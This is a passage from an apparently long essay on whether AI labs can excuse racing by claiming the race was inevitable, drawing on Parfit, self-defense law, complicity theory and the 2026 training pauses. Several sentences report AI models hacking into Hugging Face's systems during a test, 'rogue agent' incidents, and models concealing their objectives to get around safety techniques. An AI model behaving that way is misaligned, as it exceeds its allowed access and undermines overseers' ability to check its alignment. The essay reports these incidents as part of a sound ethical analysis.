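In 1984 Derek Parfit defended the appeal to groups, the argument that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. His example was two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. He withdrew this argument in the 1988 draft. Neither man made him worse off, he reasoned, since he would have died anyway. He concluded that, judged with full knowledge of the facts, the men acted wrongly together but neither acted wrongly individually.

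Parfit still blamed the gunmen, because he thought blame depends on what people have reason to believe when they act. If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing someone, and each is as guilty as a successful murderer. A founder who did not know that the race would happen anyway is in a similar position. If historians later prove that it was inevitable, he will have been lucky, but that will not show that he acted well. He has a much better defense if he had strong evidence when he started that the race would happen without him.

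Parfit also compared these problems to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. In some cases people stand in a flat valley, where no one can reach higher ground alone but trying doesn't make things worse. In others they stand on a low peak, where anyone who moves alone goes downhill.

A founder who says only that the race would have happened anyway implies that staying out could not have hurt the public. It might even have helped if others had stayed out too, and Parfit thought that even a slight chance of this is a reason to try. To give the public's safety as a reason for entering, the founder has to make the prevention argument, which claims that staying out alone would have harmed the public by leaving the field to someone worse. The inevitability of the race does not establish that claim.

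### Probability, time and intensity

"It would have happened anyway" can also hide several different effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race has an 80 percent chance of happening if a founder stays out and a 90 percent chance if he enters. Suppose also that his entry never prevents a race, and that any race starts a year earlier if he enters.

If he enters and a race follows, he can fairly say that it would probably have happened without him, since the odds of that are eight to one. But his entry also halves the chance of avoiding a race, from 20 percent to 10.

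His entry also makes the race start a year earlier. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe without a race, a 9 percent chance with the later race, and a 10 percent chance with the earlier one because safety researchers have had less time. An extra competitor also makes the race closer. Suppose this leads the labs to skip some safety tests, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent.

| Founder's effect | Chance of a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Overall risk |
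|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 80% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Makes a race more likely | 90% | 9% | 8.1% |
| Also brings it forward a year | 90% | 10% | 9.0% |
| Also makes it closer | 90% | 12% | 10.8% |

His entry adds 3.6 percentage points of risk, and only a quarter of that comes from making a race more likely. If a race had been certain with or without him, he would still have raised the risk from 9 percent to 12 percent.

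Hastening an event matters even if the event is inevitable. Everyone dies, and Parfit thought that killing is wrong only because it shortens a life. A founder could argue that an earlier race is safer, perhaps because slower computers make progress more gradual. If so, hastening the race would count in his favor, but he would have to defend that claim, and the inevitability of a race does not support it.

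How much a new entrant intensifies the race depends on how many competitors there already are. In the 2013 model of an AI race, a second team raised the danger far more than a fifth did. A late entrant can therefore say with some justice that it added little. But it may still make the race harder to end, because four labs have to stop to end a five-lab race, compared with one in a two-lab race. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that people can have reason to avoid an act because it makes a bad outcome more secure, even if the outcome would have occurred without it.

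The example leaves out any good the founder does. Suppose his lab's good conduct leads every lab to be more careful. To offset the harm from his entry, that extra care would have to cut the chance of catastrophe in a race from 12 percent to 8 percent, a one-third reduction. A smaller reduction would leave the public worse off than if he had never entered.

### The race was coming, but the lab could have stayed out

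All these arguments are about whether a lab caused the race. A person can also lose a defense by exposing himself to a danger he did not cause, as the contrast between German and Anglo-American law showed.

*Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) describes a New Zealand case that illustrates the difference. A man assaulted a woman, dragged her to a beach and left her unconscious, or nearly so, below the tide line, where she drowned. The tide would have come in whatever he did, but it reached her only because he had put her there.

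Even if an AI race was inevitable, founders who joined it chose to expose their company to its pressures, since they could have stayed out. The claim that others would have raced anyway therefore doesn't support the excuse that the company must race to survive. It can even weaken that excuse. A founder who believed from the start that a race was coming knew what kind of pressure he was choosing, and the Model Penal Code's duress rule requires that kind of awareness before it denies the defense. Altman's 2015 email, in which he told Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, is evidence of a belief close to this.

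Duress is a personal defense. A getaway driver cannot save his by proving that the gang had another driver ready, and the founder likewise cannot save an excuse by replying that someone else would have started a similar company. In that case, someone else would now be under pressure and need an excuse.

A better reply is that some founders would have been in the race anyway. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, so they would have faced competitive pressure there if they had stayed. But they had chosen that job too, and they could have left it for work outside the race.

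The prevention version is easier to defend. If a careless rival would have been just as dangerous without the lab, then the lab's decision to enter does not count against its plea to protect people from that rival. Overdetermination is therefore an answer here, but usually only a partial one. In the numerical example, two-thirds of the final risk would have existed even if the founder had stayed out, but he cannot treat the other third as a danger he merely found.

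### Safer but no faster?

A lab that says it entered the race to prevent harm has to be careful about also saying that its entry made no difference to the race, because that raises the question of why its entry would make a difference to safety. Founders who deny contributing to the race but claim to make AI safer have to argue that their entry changed how carefully other labs work but not how fast.

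The first lab to publish a safety policy may have a large effect because other labs can easily copy it, but the speed of the race may depend mostly on chips and money that competitors would have used anyway. In his email, Altman made a different claim of this kind, that a new lab could change who built advanced AI first but not whether anyone built it. That claim is coherent, but it doesn't address whether a new lab would change how soon advanced AI was built.

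A lab's influence on its rivals' safety practices and its influence on their speed often work in the same way. Labs watch each other's products, hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers. There is evidence that Anthropic had both effects. Rivals published safety frameworks like its own, but rumors of its chatbot also hurried the launch of ChatGPT. A founder who claims to improve rivals' safety practices without affecting their speed needs evidence that the lab has one effect and not the other.

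Useful evidence would include rivals' plans from before and after the lab entered, and safety measures that a rival adopted because of the lab and kept when they became expensive. Owen made the railroad prove that the other fire had a natural cause or was much larger. It seems fair to put a similar burden of proof on a lab that defends itself by saying the race was inevitable, since it chose to enter and knows more than its critics about its dealings with competitors.

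Critics should also apply the "it would have happened anyway" argument consistently. If they give Anthropic no credit for the safety policies others copied, because governments were already demanding such policies, they should also drop most of the blame for hurrying OpenAI, which was already considering a chat assistant.

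## Can a lab regain its excuse by withdrawing?

Some people who lose the right to self-defense by starting a fight can legally regain it if they stop and make sure the other person knows they have stopped. If a lab can do something similar, its founders' fault in entering the race need not count against it forever, even though they cannot take back that decision.

### How an aggressor loses self-defense and gets it back

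Suppose Max shoves Sam in a bar and Sam starts hitting him. Max is the initial aggressor, so in many American states he cannot claim self-defense if he hits back. If Max drops his hands, says he is finished and backs away, and Sam comes after him anyway, Max regains the right to defend himself. Robinson, who surveyed the state statutes in 1985, explains this on the ground that force is lawful only when necessary. Once Max has visibly stopped, Sam has no need to hit him, so Sam's next punch is an unlawful attack.

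State laws differ on who counts as having started a fight. Under the aggressor rule, only physical force counts, so a man who insults someone can still claim self-defense. Other states deny the defense to anyone who "provoked" the other person's unlawful force. Courts seem to apply this rule only to people who were at fault, though read literally it also covers a man whose neighbor attacks him over the color he painted his house. In a 1963 Arizona case, a man returned to a clubroom where he had quarreled over a dice game, and killed the other player in a second fight. The lower court held that going back was enough to count as provocation. The state supreme court reversed his conviction, because an act forfeits self-defense only if it is "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict".

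In thirteen of the states Robinson lists, an aggressor can recover the defense by withdrawing, but a person who provoked the fight to get an excuse for using force never can. Alaska is an exception and lets both recover it.

In Iowa, a provoker also regains the defense if the response is "grossly disproportionate" and he reasonably believes he is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If Sam answers Max's shove with a knife, Max does not have to withdraw before defending himself. Florida and Illinois have a similar rule for provokers in mortal danger, but the provoker must first have tried every reasonable means of escape. Robinson cannot see why other states restore the defense when the response is unnecessary but not when it is excessive, since both are unjustified.

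### Ferzan on provocateurs

Why should someone who provokes an attack lose the right to resist it? Ferzan's *Provocateurs* discusses a case that a Washington judge imagined. A white supremacist shouts racial abuse at the funeral of a civil rights leader. Some of the mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them dead. The mourners were wrong to attack him, since words do not justify violence, and people may normally defend themselves against a wrongful attack. Yet it seems clear that he may not shoot, so he has lost his usual right to defend himself even though his provocation gave the mourners no right to attack him.

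Ferzan argues that someone who knowingly creates the risk of an attack, without good reason, cannot complain about the attack or fight it off. Both conditions are required. A woman who goes out knowing that a bully is waiting for her keeps her right to self-defense, because she is free to leave her home.

On this account, a provoker changes what he and one other person owe each other. Someone who carelessly starts a fire and then has to burn a neighbor's field does not change what he and the neighbor owe each other in the same way. Ferzan therefore doubts that the single theory Robinson hoped for can cover every self-created defense.

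Alexander judges the taunt and the shooting separately, and thinks provokers keep the right to defend themselves. Ferzan accepts his method when the danger is to somebody else. In *Othello*, for example, Iago's lies drive Othello to kill Desdemona, and Iago would have had a duty to stop him if he could. The two disagree only about provokers who put themselves in danger. Ferzan thinks they lose the right. Her view fits the funeral case better, but it requires an account of how responsible we are for other people's choices.

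Ferzan describes a dispute on that point between the legal philosophers Antony Duff and Michael Moore. Duff thinks that some of other people's choices are not our business, so a doctor who prescribes contraceptives need not consider whether they make underage sex easier. Moore replies that our freedom to take risks ourselves does not let us impose them on others. Ferzan partly agrees with each and does not settle where to draw the line. A lab that regards its rivals' haste as their own affair is relying on a view like Duff's. Moore's reply seems stronger in this case, because the haste endangers the public as well as the companies.

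### What would count as withdrawal?

Founding a company is closer to provoking someone than to shoving them. On Ferzan's account, a founder who had a good enough reason to enter the race never lost his excuse, so he doesn't need to regain it. The withdrawal rule matters only for a lab that was at fault.

Max regains the right to hit Sam, but that right never extends to bystanders, and a dangerous training run mostly threatens bystanders. So withdrawing cannot by itself give a lab permission to put the public at risk. It can only stop the lab's old fault from counting against it. If a lab really withdraws and later resumes, its critics should judge its plea as they would judge one from a lab that had no part in starting the race.

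By analogy, a lab would have to meet three conditions.

1. It actually stops the conduct that puts pressure on its rivals, which is mainly developing and releasing more capable models.
2. Its rivals can see that it has stopped.
3. They press on regardless.

A lab that left the field for good would fully meet the first condition, but it would no longer be doing anything that needed an excuse. The rule is more useful for a lab that pauses and may start again. A pause counts if it covers the work that matters and lasts long enough for rivals to respond. A lab that paused for a week only to claim later that it had tried would look more like the person who provokes a fight to get an excuse.

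A lab that slows down is like Max hitting Sam less hard. Sam is better off, but Max is still fighting. A lab that offers to stop if others do is like Max promising to stop punching as soon as Sam does. The offer can be sincere, and it may be the only way to get everyone to stop, but the lab has not yet withdrawn by making it.

Withdrawing does little to restore the survival version of the race excuse. A lab that stops and survives has shown that it could stop. If it then returns to recover its market share, it chooses the same pressure again, knowing what it is like. Withdrawing helps the prevention version more, because if rivals carry on after the lab stops, that is evidence that the danger from them no longer depends on anything the lab is doing.

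### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first leading lab to disclose a pause. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, added a second reason for concern, early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for success) on its latest deployment models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run on hold, but smaller runs continued.

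By 11 September, OpenAI had released Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access.

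Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it too had paused some training for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the second leading lab to disclose such a pause, so Google, Meta and xAI had apparently not announced any by then.

Both companies also talked about stopping together. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a slowdown or pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September, Sam Altman was telling OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down and hoped to coordinate a pause with its rivals. An industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge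 AI Development*. But antitrust law is a poor excuse for not stopping alone, because that requires no agreement.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and announced, without waiting for its rivals, that it was postponing its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

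| Step | What stopped | What continued | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs; release of Astra | Partial pause |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Other work | Partial pause |
| Altman, September | Nothing yet | Development | Offer to stop together |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Research; sale of current models | Slowing, with a partial pause |

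### Did either lab withdraw?

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate, but it does not meet the first condition. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small because research continues during the delay, and if researchers keep finding improvements, the next model can make up most of the lost time.

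Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, a less prominent part of the announcement that could matter more. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, the group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Dario Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

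Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because he is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic's position, while they are estimating how much it helps everyone else. A delay that hurts Anthropic is good evidence of sincerity. But an aggressor regains the right to self-defense by stopping, however much or little he loses by it, and Anthropic is still competing. Eleven days before the announcement, it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

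The second condition is that rivals can see the withdrawal. Anthropic's summer pause did not meet this condition for at least part of its length, because the company disclosed the pause only afterwards or near the end. The November delay was public from the day of the essay, but outsiders cannot easily check it. In the comments on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that someone would expose a fake pause.

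Anthropic has accepted that announcements are not enough. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June the company argued a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Anthropic may be building a way to show this. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. A public report from them on what stopped and when would be much better evidence of a slowdown than an essay by the chief executive.

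It is too early to test the third condition for a delay that runs until January. The summer pauses probably overlapped, so neither company could fairly complain that the other had kept going. OpenAI also linked its return to better security and did not blame its competitors. Better security is a good reason to resume training, but it suggests that OpenAI stopped for safety and always meant to carry on racing.

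Neither company claims to have withdrawn. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promises to stop if he ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The companies' pauses still deserve credit because they may have prevented harm, but they do not cancel any fault in how the labs entered the race.

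Lifland's own proposal comes much closer to the legal rule. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A single lab could follow the same sequence, but its pause would prove less because its American rivals could take its place.

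### Would stopping hand the lead to someone worse?

One of StanislavKrym's readers uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance when anybody else does, the reader argues, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

As with the founders' decision to enter, the answer depends on whether Anthropic would finish first and how much its presence makes the other labs hurry. If Anthropic has only an even chance of finishing first, and its presence lowers the others' chance of success from 60 to 40 percent, it gains nothing by staying. The reply needs evidence about how rivals behave, and a pause is one way to get it.

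The objection is also weaker against a short pause than against leaving. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead were six months, a six-week pause would use up about a quarter of it. A year-long pause could use up all of it.

Ferzan's discussion of Iago gives the labs a better argument. Once Iago has set Othello on Desdemona, he cannot fulfill his duty by leaving the room. Ferzan points to the Model Penal Code, which lets conspirators plead that they abandoned a crime only if they also prevented it from succeeding. If a lab helped create a danger to the public, walking away may be the wrong response. The lab should do whatever best reduces the danger, which might include staying near the frontier.

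But this argument requires the lab to reduce the danger, and a lab that stays in the race may increase it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence while also encouraging them to be responsible. He also points to Amodei's concession that a lab need not lead to set an example. A lab that gave up the lead but stayed in the race would remove some of the pressure on rivals without leaving AI development to them.

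### Who has to be told?

Max has to convince only Sam that he has withdrawn, but a lab has to convince several rivals, some of them abroad, and they may not believe it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately.

A lab can tell all its competitors that it has withdrawn with one public announcement. Interpreting what they do next is harder. If Sam keeps hitting Max after Max has backed away, Sam is plainly ignoring the withdrawal. But if one of five labs stops, each of the other four still has three competitors. They may carry on because of each other, in which case they would have done so however clearly the first lab had announced its withdrawal.

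If rivals keep racing after a lab withdraws, the danger continues without the lab, and that is enough for the prevention version of the excuse, whatever the rivals' reasons. The survival version would need something closer to a continued attack on the lab itself, and rivals racing each other are not attacking a lab that has left.

Iowa's rule, which lifts the duty to withdraw first when the other side's reaction is grossly disproportionate, fits AI labs poorly. It protects people who reasonably fear death or serious injury, whereas a company in this position fears losing customers. If a lab entered cautiously and a rival reacted by abandoning its safety tests, that would seem grossly disproportionate, but no documented reaction fits that description well. Even OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT brought the launch forward by only about four months.

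### What a lab leaves behind

A lab that withdraws cannot take back its published methods or make its former employees forget what they learned. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its rivals would still know that scaling up language models works.

A lab can still withdraw even if its earlier actions have a lasting influence. Max's first blow may have broken Sam's nose, but Max can regain the right to self-defense by backing away, because he only has to stop fighting. He is still responsible for the injury. Similarly, a lab's lasting influence is a reason to hold it responsible for what it did earlier, even after it has stopped.

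A lab's earlier conduct limits the excuse it can give if it pauses and later resumes. Suppose it pauses for a year while a careless rival keeps going, using methods the lab published and researchers it trained. The lab can truthfully say that the rival ignored its pause, but it can't deny contributing to the danger, because its methods and researchers helped the rival move faster. If publishing those methods was reckless, the lab is still at fault for that part of the danger, even after pausing.

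## Do later employees, executives and investors inherit the fault?

Seven people founded Anthropic. It had about 5,300 employees by the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), so almost everyone who works there had no part in the decision to enter the race. If that decision was a fault, it is still the company's fault. People who joined later don't inherit a share of it, but they can be at fault for joining.

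### The company stays the same

In law a company is a person, and it remains the same person when its directors, staff and shareholders change. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone compared a corporation to the Thames, which stays the same river while its water changes. A company that sold a dangerous drug in 2015 can still owe damages after everyone who sold it has retired.

That rule determines who pays, but to blame a company we also need a reason to think it can be at fault. The philosopher Peter French gave one in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). Unlike a mob, which is only the people in it, a company has a structure that fixes who decides what and which decisions count as the company's own. This structure lets the company act on reasons that may not be anyone's personal reasons, and the company outlasts the people who work in it.

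*Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, strengthened the argument with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a lab's policy allows a training run only if rivals pose a serious danger and the lab's safeguards are adequate. The lab's three directors disagree.

| | Rivals are a serious danger | Safeguards are adequate | Start the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
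| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions and then applies its policy, it starts a run that two of its three directors think it should not start. List and Pettit conclude that blaming only individuals can leave some responsibility for a bad decision unassigned. They would hold the group responsible too, if it can understand the choice and control what its members do.

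On either account, OpenAI is the same agent that entered the race in 2015, although Musk, Sutskever and Karpathy have left. When a company pleads that it has no choice, it is fair to ask how it got into that position, whoever now speaks for it. This holds even if skeptics are right to doubt that a company can deserve blame as a person does.

A company can't easily escape its past by reorganizing. When two companies merge, the surviving company takes over the other's liabilities. Under American law, a company that buys only another's assets generally does not take on the seller's liabilities unless it agreed to, the sale amounts to a merger, the buyer is really the seller under a new name, or the parties meant to cheat creditors. By analogy, a lab that moved its staff and models into a new company would keep its fault. Anthropic is not OpenAI's successor in this sense, because it never took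 over OpenAI's business. Its founders brought with them only the responsibility for their own past conduct.

### What newcomers answer for

Someone who was at school in 2015 cannot have been reckless about founding OpenAI. Even under a demanding theory of complicity, they are not responsible for it. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that we are accountable for what a group does when we intentionally play a part in it, even if our part makes no difference. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many bombers took part that hardly any crewman affected the outcome. On this view, an employee shares responsibility for a training run she helps with, even if the lab would have managed without her. But if she joined after the lab was founded, she did not take part in founding it, just as a man who joined a bomber squadron after Dresden did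 not take part in that raid.

He did, however, choose to join a bomber squadron. In *Hasan*, Lord Bingham's rule on duress applies to anyone who voluntarily "becomes or remains associated" with criminals when he should know that they may put him under compulsion. The labs are not criminal gangs, but the distinction between becoming and remaining associated is useful here too. People who become associated with a lab answer for what they could have known at the time and, if they stay, for what they have learned since.

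A person who joins an AI lab in 2026 has far less excuse than OpenAI's founders for being surprised by competitive pressure. To predict that pressure, the founders had a simple mathematical model, a few pages of Bostrom's book and their own guesses about Google. The new employee can read statements by the lab's leaders that they cannot safely hold back alone, and can learn that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind in February 2026.

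Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, so he must have joined after it dropped its pledge. Mills also reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. As Stanciuc (2026) summarizes his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, which is how an individual employee might plead the race excuse.

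Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some employees have a weaker prevention argument than they think. An employee who accepts her colleagues' fears about rivals without checking them may be at fault for misjudging the emergency, even though she did nothing to start the race.

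Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back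 even if doing so hurt the company.

We cannot tell from anonymous sources how many employees share these fears. But the reports make it hard for anyone who joins now to claim ignorance, and they raise the same question about those who remain. Baroness Hale worried about people who find it hard to leave a violent partner. Leaving a lab, by contrast, is usually expensive rather than dangerous, and many staff can afford it. D'Ancona calculates that the average Anthropic employee was worth $59 million on paper at the opening share price, though that average is a poor guide to what recent recruits hold.

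### Four people

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade such cases by multiplying three factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, and how much the help contributes. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew. Because these factors are multiplied, a helper who knows everything but contributes almost nothing deserves little blame, though Lepora and Goodin add more if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

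Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide, many of the killers controlled refugee camps across the border and lived partly on the aid sent there. Some sections of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity for which Lepora had worked, pulled out in protest, while others stayed longer to treat the sick. Lepora and Goodin think those who stayed were complicit to some degree and may still have been right to stay.

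The table compares four people on knowledge, contribution and replaceability. It assumes that the lab is at fault for entering the race.

| Person | Knowledge of the race | Contribution to it | Would someone else have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who joins in 2026 | Very good | Usually small | Perhaps, but less carefully |
| Chief executive appointed in 2026 | Very good | Large | Someone would take the post, but might decide differently |
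| Investor at the founding | Depends on the year | Possibly large | Less certain when few people would fund a lab |
| Buyer of shares after the public offering | Very good | Almost none | Almost certainly |

**The safety researcher** joins to test models for dangerous behavior. Her work may still help the lab compete, because a safer model is easier to sell and her reputation reassures customers. Kutz would count her as a participant in the lab's project whatever her private aims. Her best defense, like the prison officer's, is that somebody careful has to do the job. It is a good defense if she can delay a release or persuade people who can. If a manager asks her to cut a test short because a rival is about to launch, she cannot claim that the pressure surprised her, and agreeing would undermine her reason for being there.

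The defense also depends on the employee's job. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, but his work was pretraining, which makes models more capable. A pretraining researcher can hope to make the company more careful, but he has to weigh that hope against the effect of his own work.

Suppose a later chief executive, who had no part in founding the company, approves a dangerous run because a careless rival is close to training something worse. Under forfeiture, the company loses its justification because of its founders' fault, but he keeps his, even though both plead it for the same decision. Robinson saw the same oddity in the case of two people burning one field. Earlier-act liability gives a more sensible result, because the run is justified for both or for neither, and only the company answers for the founding.

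But his clean record will not last long. He sets the release dates and signs the contracts, so within a year or two much of the pressure on the company will come from his own choices. If his only excuse is that the company must race to survive, that excuse is weak from his first day, because he took the job knowing about the race.

**The early investor** is the only one of the four who may share the original fault, because her money helped the lab enter the race. Whether she does depends largely on what she knew at the time. If she backed Anthropic on the understanding that it would stay behind the frontier, as some early investors reportedly did, she is not to blame for the later change unless she could have resisted it and did not.

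Amodei's own defense helps explain that change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces his reply to his critic Nathan Calvin, in which he says he has "learned repeatedly" that the race to the top is far more effective when the company is at the frontier. If he learned this from experience, it may justify the company's later decisions, but it cannot have been a reason for anyone to invest at the start.

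**The buyer of shares** in 2026 had the best information of all, because Anthropic had to put the risks in writing.

### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that this worry exists even inside the company. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure whether they were aligned.

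In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and that it would not slow the frontier on its own. Five weeks later, however, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Nolan thinks the filing may contain the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is better evidence of what share buyers were told than of what executives believe.

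A buyer who read it knew what she was paying for, but she had very little influence over Anthropic. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic receives nothing when existing holders sell their shares, whether in the offering or on the stock exchange afterwards. A higher share price helps it recruit staff and raise money, but one small buyer has no noticeable effect on the price. Under Lepora and Goodin's method, she deserves hardly any blame. A fund that bought billions of dollars of new shares would deserve more, because that money pays for training.

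The same facts weaken the company's own survival excuse, because its executives cannot easily say that shareholders force them to race. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders bought on those terms and cannot outvote the founders. Mowshowitz calculates that the company already had $131 billion on hand before the offering, but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic chose to make those commitments, and they probably put more pressure on it than its shareholders do.

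### Would blame drive careful people away?

People who care about safety feel blame more than people who don't. If critics condemn everyone who joins a lab, the careful people may leave or never apply, and the next dangerous training run will go ahead with fewer people to object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten safety researchers independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. The team will miss it about 11 percent of the time. If five leave, the rest will miss it about 33 percent of the time.

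This objection is a strong reason not to blame people indiscriminately. A careful researcher with real influence had a good reason to join, so critics have no ground to condemn her for prior fault. Someone without a good excuse may still do more good by staying and refusing to cut corners than by leaving. The objection also obliges labs that cite their careful staff as evidence of caution to listen to them. Several employees told Axios in November that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

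A single departure does much less harm than a mass one. If one of the ten researchers leaves, the chance of missing the flaw rises only from about 11 to 13 percent, and she may achieve more outside. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Two months later Coxon was still urging a slowdown (Grayson, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, 2026). The tenth researcher to resign would probably attract far less attention and raise the chance of missing the flaw much more.

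Those who stay at Anthropic also have some formal power. The company planned to give non-founder employees a special class of shares with votes on limited matters, and Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders ever ask the staff to help overrule it so the company can keep up with its rivals, an employee who votes yes will be responsible for his own choice, however recently he joined.

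## Can a state plead an AI race it helped to create?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the race excuse for a whole country when he said that America can't pause because China won't. International law has a rule for states that plead an emergency they helped to cause, and it is harsher than most of the rules for individuals.

### Article 25

The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers who work for the United Nations, finished its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Courts and arbitrators generally accept article 25 as a correct statement of the law on necessity, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under article 25, a state may break an international obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it owes the obligation to, or of the international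 community as a whole. The state loses the plea under article 25(2)(b) if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

This clause does not mention fault, so a state can lose its plea because of policies that looked sensible when it adopted them. The commission does, however, require the state's contribution to be substantial. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, the defense of the camper with the broken muffler depends on what he knew or should have known. The closest domestic rule to the clause is Colorado's, which denies the choice-of-evils defense even to people who contributed blamelessly to the situation.

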